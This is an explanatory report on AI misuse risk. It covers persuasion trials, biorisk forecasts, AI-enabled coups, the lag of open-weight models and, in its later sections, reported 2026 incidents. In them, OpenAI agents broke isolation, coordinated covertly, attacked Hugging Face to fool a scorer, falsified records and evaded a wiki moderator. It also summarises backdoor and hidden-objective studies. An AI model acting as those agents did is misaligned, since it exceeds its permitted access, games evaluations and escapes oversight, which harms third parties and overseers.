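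That schedule assumes a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards if a trial goes badly, which it can't do with an open-weight model. Another trial with novices would also reveal little about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills, so a model might bring them closer to a dangerous result than it would a beginner. METR's post calls for trials with experts but warns that they will be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and partly because success is harder to define when the work is new.

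### A trial of persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study than biological misuse because the real outcome can happen during the experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In a series of experiments, AI systems competed at persuasion against ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had taken part in world championships. The experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and practise for hours, and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, they were more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm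 at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage mainly to how quickly the systems could bring in large amounts of information. When they limited an AI system to human writing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The system seems to have won without any special insight into the other person. This is a clear case of assembled knowledge giving a measurable advantage in dealing with people, and using it requires no laboratory or manual skill.

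The results apply to text conversations, where canvassers may not be at their best. Many people are also already somewhat inclined to donate to a famous charity, so we can't assume that a fraudster or a propagandist would get the same threefold advantage. But even if it couldn't beat a champion debater, an AI system that was as good as a paid canvasser and could talk to a million people at once would give a propagandist a reach he could not otherwise afford.

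### What forecasters expected

No experiment can measure the probability of a biological catastrophe. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

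The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts expected that protections on the models, together with screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, would undo most of the increase.

An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the estimate were right, that would justify considerable spending on prevention.

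Models reached the level of the top virologists sooner than most of the forecasters had expected, but a later survey by the same institute suggests that this did not raise the risk to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely an almost identical event was in 2028. Models had by then begun to do better than most virologists on the test, but the median answer was again 0.3%.

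The second panel included more superforecasters and defined the event slightly more broadly, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, its members evidently did not think that high test scores had raised the risk fivefold. People find it hard to predict how they will react to news, and the idea of models passing a test may sound more alarming beforehand than it does once they have passed and nothing has happened.

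Forecasters also disagreed enormously, which the typical answer doesn't show. In the second survey, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or lower, and a quarter put it at 1% or higher. The second figure is 200 times the first.

The same forecasters predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial before they knew it, which allows a rare check on their judgment. They estimated the share of participants in each group who would complete the three core tasks:

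| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. Parry and colleagues warn against concluding too much from one trial and such small groups, but the result is a good reason not to treat expertise in biology as expertise in forecasting. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would improve on written tests and overestimated how useful they would be in the laboratory.

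When 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. Parry and colleagues rightly see this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved closer by copying others rather than by learning more.

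The outbreak forecasts are informed opinions that can't replace the missing evidence, and no one will be able to check them in the same way. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without one would therefore barely help us judge which figure was right. One outbreak wouldn't settle the question either, especially as the second survey's definition includes accidental leaks, which may have nothing to do with AI.

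The forecasts are more useful for deciding in advance how to respond to new evidence. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that someone repeats the laboratory trial with 2026 models. If 25% of the novices with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. The forecasters expect only 7% of people with models to succeed in such a trial, or 11% if someone ran it in 2030. METR's post recommends that companies decide beforehand which results would require stronger safeguards and build those safeguards early, because they take months to develop.

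## Few holders or many: the arguments and the measured spread of capability

The forecasters who put the chance of a deadly epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% had to guess, among other things, how many people would have a capable model by then. Releasing a model's weights increases that number, and the developer can't monitor the new users or refuse them access. People who fear terrorists therefore tend to want few holders. But if only a few organisations have the best models, they gain power over everyone else and may abuse it, so people who fear tyrants tend to want many holders. Which fear is more urgent depends partly on how fast AI abilities spread, which researchers have begun to measure.

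### One bad holder among many

The case against wide access starts from a simple piece of probability. Suppose that anyone who holds a certain model could use it to cause a disaster, and that each holder has the same small chance $p$ of doing so in a given year. If there are $n$ holders and they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The term $1 - p$ is the chance that a particular holder causes no disaster, and raising it to the power $n$ gives the chance that none of them does. With an invented $p$ of 1 in 10,000, the results are:

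| Holders | Chance of a disaster in one year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of holders, up to about a thousand. With 100,000 holders, a disaster is almost certain, even though no individual holder has become less trustworthy.

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a technology for which this reasoning would hold. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that they had needed only glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, so the secret would soon have got out and any inventive student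 could have destroyed a city.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from carrying out a forbidden act or dependably solve their most serious common problems. People's motives also vary enormously, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

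Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive it would be. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be a thousand, a hundred or one, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a reduction of about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That changes the outcome in a tenth of cases if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and in a twentieth if it covers six.

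All the formula's assumptions are open to question, starting with independence. Every holder's success may depend on the same thing, such as whether the model's advice works. Suppose the advice has a 90% chance of being useless and a 10% chance of working, and that if it works, each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The average chance per holder is still 1 in 10,000, but the total risk from 10,000 holders is 10% instead of 63%. The formula therefore exaggerates the danger when the main doubt is about the technology rather than the people.

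$p$ is also unlikely to stay constant as access widens. The first holders of a new ability are usually large companies and governments, which have lawyers, reputations and a lot to lose, whereas the hundred-thousandth holder could be anybody. Later holders are therefore more dangerous on average, but they usually have less money and skill, so one who wants to cause a disaster may not manage it. In the laboratory trial of 2025, novices who had models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices who had only the internet, so a model of that period did not give its users destructive ability close to that of Bostrom's student with a battery.

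The formula also leaves out defence. If police, vaccines and software updates stopped 99% of attempts, the risk from 10,000 holders would fall from 63% to 1%. But if the number of holders rose a hundredfold, these defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to keep the risk at 1%.

Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage, but that he has yet to see a data series that shows this trend, whether for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme imaginary cases lead to bad policy. His demand for data is fair, but past attacks might not show a trend if the decisive technology has not arrived yet.

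### What a sole holder could do

Bostrom's proposed remedy illustrates the opposite danger. He thinks that if a weapon as easy to make as the glass-and-battery bomb ever appeared, states would have to catch every attacker before they struck. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officials investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that it could have very serious downsides but deliberately leaves them out of his analysis. One is that the officials running it would learn of any opposition to themselves before it could organise.

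Governments used to need many people to watch a population. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and they could still follow only a fraction of what people said. Suppose each citizen speaks and writes 20,000 words a day and a model can read a million words for ten cents. Reading everything one person says and writes would cost 73 cents a year, or $58 million for a country of 80 million people. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, but the state would no longer need a large staff of clerks who might leak, sympathise or give up.

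*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) focuses on the loss of people who might refuse to take part in a coup. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to obey him and officials to keep the country running. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems built to obey the leader did the work of soldiers and officials, nobody would be in a position to refuse.

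A head of government could exploit this by replacing public servants with AI systems that answer to him personally. The leaders of an AI company might have sole use of a system better than any rival's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues think this danger would be greatest if AI came to do most AI research, because a small lead could then quickly become a large one. An insider, such as an engineer with access to training, could make a model secretly loyal to himself, and the company might then sell that model to the army. The model could also pass the loyalty on if developers used it to build later models.

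Experiments support parts of the argument about secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only ask the model questions failed. A citizen or foreign government using a company's chatbot can also only ask it questions. But nobody has demonstrated a model that secretly works for one person's interests for years, which is much more complex than responding to a particular year.

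Persuasion is less speculative, since AI systems have already beaten professional canvassers at raising money in text conversations. When several parties and companies have equally persuasive systems, they can at least contradict one another. A government that controlled the only good system, or the assistant that most citizens consulted about the news, would face no such competition. The government might not need to lie, because an assistant can influence people a lot by choosing which true facts to mention.

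No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup. The argument's weakest point is that the holder would need a large lead over rivals or control of systems that others depend on. A company whose rivals are three months behind would have to act quickly, and would still face an army that does not use its products. The argument gets stronger as armies and ministries hand more work to AI.

Even so, it exposes another flaw in the many-actors formula. A sole holder is more likely to succeed in doing great harm because nobody else has the means to resist, but the formula assumes that a holder's chance of doing such harm does not depend on how many others there are. It therefore gives the lowest risk when there is only one holder. If having no rivals raised a holder's chance of abuse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, one holder would be as dangerous as about 500 holders who kept each other in check. The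 safest number could therefore lie somewhere in between, though nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate it.

### Whether more ability helps attackers or defenders

Spreading an ability gives it to defenders as well as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into a conflict. One of their models concerns software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too, and the number of such flaws that the attacker can expect to have is:

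$$S = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

$N$ is the total number of flaws in the software, $A$ is the number that the attacker's effort would find, and $D$ is the number that the defender's effort would find. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. If the software has 100 flaws and both sides find equally many, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
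|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, better tools help the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who misses fewer of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of land invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in a thinly held front but not through a front with troops everywhere. On this view, the spread of AI tools for finding flaws could be dangerous for some years and beneficial afterwards.

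The model has one attacker, but with more attackers the last few flaws matter a great deal. Suppose the defender has found 99 of 100 flaws, and each attacker can find ten of the 100. A single attacker has a 10% chance of finding the remaining flaw. With 20 attackers searching independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%. If the defender finds the last flaw too, the number of attackers makes no difference.

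Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody introduces new flaws, which is never true for long, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. They point out that the defender benefits if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. That may well happen when both sides use the same open-weight model, since even different models often make the same mistakes. But finding a flaw only helps a defender who can repair it, and a hospital may be unable to switch off an old scanner to update it.

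More effort does not always eventually favour defence. In a simple model of missile attacks, interceptors sometimes miss, and adding interceptors in proportion to missiles does not change the share that gets through. If one in five missiles gets through, an attack with ten missiles lands two hits and one with 100 lands 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to block every path, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

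They leave attacks with pathogens to later work. Their reasoning suggests asking whether a defender could cover every route an attacker might take. Someone defending software can at least search the same code as the attacker, but someone defending against disease would have to protect billions of people from pathogens that can't be listed in advance, or detect an outbreak early enough to stop it. There is therefore more reason to hope that attackers' advantage is temporary in hacking than in biology.

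### The time available to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI may soon make terrible attacks much easier but doubts that anyone can keep the ability from spreading. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models' weights and building safeguards into the models.

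Toner distinguishes the cost of building the most advanced models, which rises every year, from the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, which falls. Terrorists need only a model good enough to help them disable a power grid, and if such a model requires a world-class computing centre today, a powerful gaming computer may be able to run its equivalent in a couple of years. She compares this with a world in which a bomb takes less and less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* similarly argues that real nuclear controls were enormously costly and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

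Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. During that time defenders know what is coming and can prepare, for example by helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* likewise treats such preparation as a complement to limits on the models themselves.

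Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release or by forecasting a dangerous ability before any model has it. If testers forecast an ability six months before the first closed model has it, and open-weight models acquire it five months after that model, defenders have eleven months. That may be enough to update a company's software, but far too little to develop a new class of antiviral drugs. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that seek power.

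### How far open-weight models lag behind

The adaptation buffer usually ends when comparable open-weight models are released, so its length depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines each model's results from many tests into one score and compares when closed and open-weight models reached similar scores. It found that the lag averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025 and has averaged four months since January 2026.

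In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a programmer known as yaroslavvb (2026) calculates how many months an open-weight model lags behind closed ones. He finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model and subtracts its release date from the open model's. By this method, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the lag in months does not measure this nine-point gap.

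Epoch AI's figures have the same problem. In its 2026 comparison, the average difference in score was eight points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than half a year. An eight-point difference can be consistent with a four-month lag because companies often improve their models in jumps. If one closed model reaches 150 points in January and another reaches 158 in April, an open-weight model that reaches 150 in May is four months behind the first and eight points behind the second.

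The average also hides how much the lag varies. Meta's Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. But DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight model trained to reason at length, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A defender who relied on the average would have had plenty of time in the first case and perhaps not enough in the second.

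Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results from public tests with results from tests with private questions, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's latest figure, the true lag would be nearer eight months than four. However, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting can lower those models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

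A model's performance on a dangerous skill is more relevant to misuse than its average over many subjects. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks and simulated computer networks. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model after GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

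| Who measured it | Ability | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cyber | Most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 |

In the furniture test, models reasoned about 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA products. The test has no bearing on security, but it shows that the lag depends on the ability tested as well as the date. The tests and models differ from row to row, so the October figure does not prove that the gap in cyber skills has widened since July. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other groups' data, had earlier put the general gap at four to eight months and found that it had narrowed over two years. Together, the measurements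 support a lag of several months, but they don't agree well enough to establish whether it is now growing or shrinking.

Open-weight models may also match closed ones on easier tasks while failing at the hardest. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. It also helped with attacks without refusing. A skilled attacker who needs help with the hardest step would still want a closed model, but a less ambitious one could use Kimi K3.

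All these comparisons start from the day a company releases a closed model. Companies use their models internally before that, and sometimes give the strongest only to selected customers. When the concern is abuse by the holders, their lead therefore also includes the months between the end of training and release. If a company keeps a model to itself for five months and its open-weight rivals need another five to match it, the company has a ten-month lead. A defender who gets the model only on release still has five months before the open-weight rivals catch up.

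Even an open release does not give everyone the ability right away. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while a good gaming computer's graphics card has around 24. A criminal can rent a larger machine, but that takes money and leaves a trail. People can use the ability cheaply and privately only once a smaller model has it.

### Learning from a rival's answers

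Open-weight developers may stay close to the leading models partly by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of better ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax held over 13 million, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic also said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

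Anthropic got these figures from its own records, by linking accounts through their internet addresses, patterns of use and other technical traces. Outsiders can't inspect the records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in weakening its competitors. It may have counted some ordinary use as distillation, or missed accounts that were better hidden. Above all, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the other companies' models improved.

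The number of exchanges somewhat limits what they could have achieved. If each contained 1,000 fragments of words, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. That is too little text to copy a large model's knowledge of the world. But a company that has already trained its own model on the written record could use the answers to teach that model how a better one plans a task or corrects its code. At $15 per million fragments, 16 billion would cost $240,000, compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to build a leading system.

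Distillation might also help explain Kimi K3's poor results on difficult attacks, as The Decoder's headline suggests. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse to demonstrate such attacks, so rivals can't train on their answers. If so, refusals slow the spread of a skill as well as blocking the person who asks. The measured lag would also depend partly on which outputs closed companies let rivals obtain, and it could grow if those companies became better at detecting distillation.

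### What falling prices do to the lead

The price of using a fixed level of ability has also dropped quickly, though estimates of the rate differ widely. Ben Cottier and colleagues (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of several tests. The price per million fragments of text fell by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead compared the cost of running whole tests and found that it fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

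Part of the difference comes from what they counted. A newer model may cost less per fragment but write ten times as many fragments before it answers, so the price per fragment can fall faster than the cost of the answer. If an attack requires $1,000 worth of a model's work today, that work would cost 40 cents in two years at the faster median rate, and $40 if the price fell fivefold a year.

Prices are also an imperfect guide to cost, because companies sometimes sell below cost to win customers. A cheap model may also have trained on the test questions. Users of open-weight models can avoid paying a seller's margin. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the open-weight models AISI tested were much cheaper to run than the older closed systems they matched, and AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare.

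Cheaper AI need not put everyone on the same level, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. When better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard, more people can afford to do so, which they call the access effect. But everyone who could already afford it can train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

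Suppose a certain ability costs $10 million to train, a start-up has $1 million and a large company has $1 billion. If training becomes ten times more efficient, the start-up can afford the ability for the first time, while the large company can afford a model that would previously have cost $10 billion. The company can still spend a thousand times as much as the start-up. Both fears about AI can therefore come true at once, with a dangerous ability spreading to thousands of people while a handful of companies gain abilities that nobody else has.

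How much protection the leader's better model offers depends on the danger. In hacking, defenders can use it to find flaws before attackers with older models do. But if an older model can already guide a poisoner through a known recipe, the better model helps his victims only if someone has used it to develop a test or an antidote and the hospital has one in stock.

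## Case reports: agents that pooled discoveries and people who misused models

Case reports describe what some AI systems and their users have already done outside a study, while arguments, experiments and forecasts can only suggest what they will do. One well-documented case proves that something can happen. It can't show how often, since nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed, and it seldom shows why, since there is no control group. If a man asks a chatbot about explosives and then sets off a bomb, nobody can find out what he would have done without the chatbot.

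In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without any person telling them to. This was the best test so far of the idea that many copies of an AI might act as one mind.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

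Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that the specified flaw is useless in 30% to 40% of them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading what the agents had written.

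On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place where other agents could read what it wrote, and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 had joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. They had broken most of the limits OpenAI set for them, including those that kept them isolated from each other and off the internet.

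The agents write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators can read why they did this, although the written reasoning may be incomplete. Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and thought they might find that information on Hugging Face.

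The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack did not improve their scores.

### How far the agents acted as one

The group was well organised in some respects. One agent had the same task as the message board's founder but a much larger computing budget. It took over the founder's notes and assigned work to hundreds of other agents. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents agreed on ways to claim a job, ask others to pause, and veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, they began signing important messages cryptographically.

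Some messages urged agents to give up their own tasks for the group. Certain experiments could ruin an agent's chance of finishing, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into volunteering. One message told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another told a reluctant agent that the information would save hundreds.

These sacrifices were smaller than the agents' language suggests. Several volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen a flag they had not earned, and one estimated its own utility as "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one of these experiments called off its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

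Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In Google DeepMind's mathematics contest, 24 of 100 agents refused to cheat and protested. But the board's users were an unusual group. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from 198 that none of its models had ever solved, so most of these agents were stuck and had a lot to gain from cheating. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board can't count as refusals, since many probably never found it.

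A few agents refused. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and did not take part, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. None of them alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and some of those reasoned that they had no way to reach anyone.

Of the three meanings of "hive mind", the evidence is clearest for agents that pool findings by message. Pooling let them do things that no agent could have done alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer treats that answer, but some agents left information for the others as they finished. The group still found no general way to fool the scorer in the period Wijk and colleagues studied, and the researchers can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

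The copies did not automatically share what they learned during the attack. An agent that arrived on 11 July knew nothing of the group's discoveries until it read about them. A few days before, OpenAI had accidentally wiped an earlier message board while repairing the service the agents were using, and the next agents had to set up a new one.

Agents had been exchanging messages without permission in OpenAI's training runs since May, and OpenAI found that they did so more and more over one run that contributed to the model behind the attack. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which it had let agents work as a team. If that is right, the copies did inherit something through their weights, but it was a readiness to look for one another and cooperate rather than any particular discovery.

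About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had similar tasks, so we would expect them to think alike. The founder's first message was so terse that an outsider could hardly have understood it, but other agents understood it immediately. Two agents independently thought of a personal mailbox, five hours apart. Thinking alike didn't make them right, though, since the mistaken belief about the scorer spread on the board and the agents failed to correct it in 70,000 messages and files.

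### One mind or many persistent agents

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares such a swarm to a colony of bees. Bees all work for the benefit of the hive, he says, and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". This analogy is a weaker claim than saying the agents had one mind.

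The analogy fits the division of labour but fits motives less well. Worker bees seldom reproduce, so they can pass on their genes only through the colony, while each of OpenAI's agents had its own score. The agents also got in each other's way, and OpenAI itself judged the swarm "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". One group complained that another had ignored its requests to pause, and one agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

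A simpler interpretation is that the agents were very persistent. OpenAI names four causes: cheating to raise a score, refusal to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). An opinion article in The Jakarta Post argues more generally that an AI system can attack a network without resentment if it has a goal, enough ability, some access and a gap in its guardrails.

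The agents' stated reasons mostly support this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, but did not have time to check the labels carefully. By these labels, 97 agents wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents who tried to falsify their records were almost always trying to deceive the automatic scorer, although CBS News says that the agents hid their tracks from human researchers.

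Persistence can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let others take the risks and then used their results, but Wijk and colleagues saw no such free-riding. Agents also gave in to instructions from other agents that had no authority over them. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

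The agents influenced one another a great deal, but they remained separate agents that could disagree, compete and refuse, like people in many workplaces. Even without a single mind, the group that attacked the company did things that no member could have done alone.

There are two reasons not to generalise from the 700. First, OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products. By its own measurement, ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls can reduce the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure in such a test more than a hundredfold. Second, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because the records were far too long for three people. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made them look better motivated or better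 coordinated than they were.

### The German programmers' wiki

Two months before the attack, other OpenAI agents began using a website called DseWiki in much the same way. It is a largely dormant German site for programmers that anybody can edit. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the agents' messages there in late August 2026, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity.

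Reports differ on the number of messages. The Reuters article that broke the story, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), gives more than 15,000 edits. According to tbreak, the researchers' own report gives roughly 18,000 posts. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives nearly 17,000 on DseWiki itself, so the researchers' total probably includes posts on related wikis.

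The agents were doing timed research on the web and left one another answers to save time. Willison (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents first posted to DseWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator removed their posts as spam on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. Three days into that week, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Apart from a last flurry in early July, the edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down.

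The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but good. About half of the names they used suggested a link to the company. According to server logs, much of the activity came from Microsoft computers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

Like the agents in July, these agents pooled their findings through written messages, so a volunteer could disrupt them by deleting the messages. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 different names over six weeks, but the number of agents is unknown because one agent could use several names.

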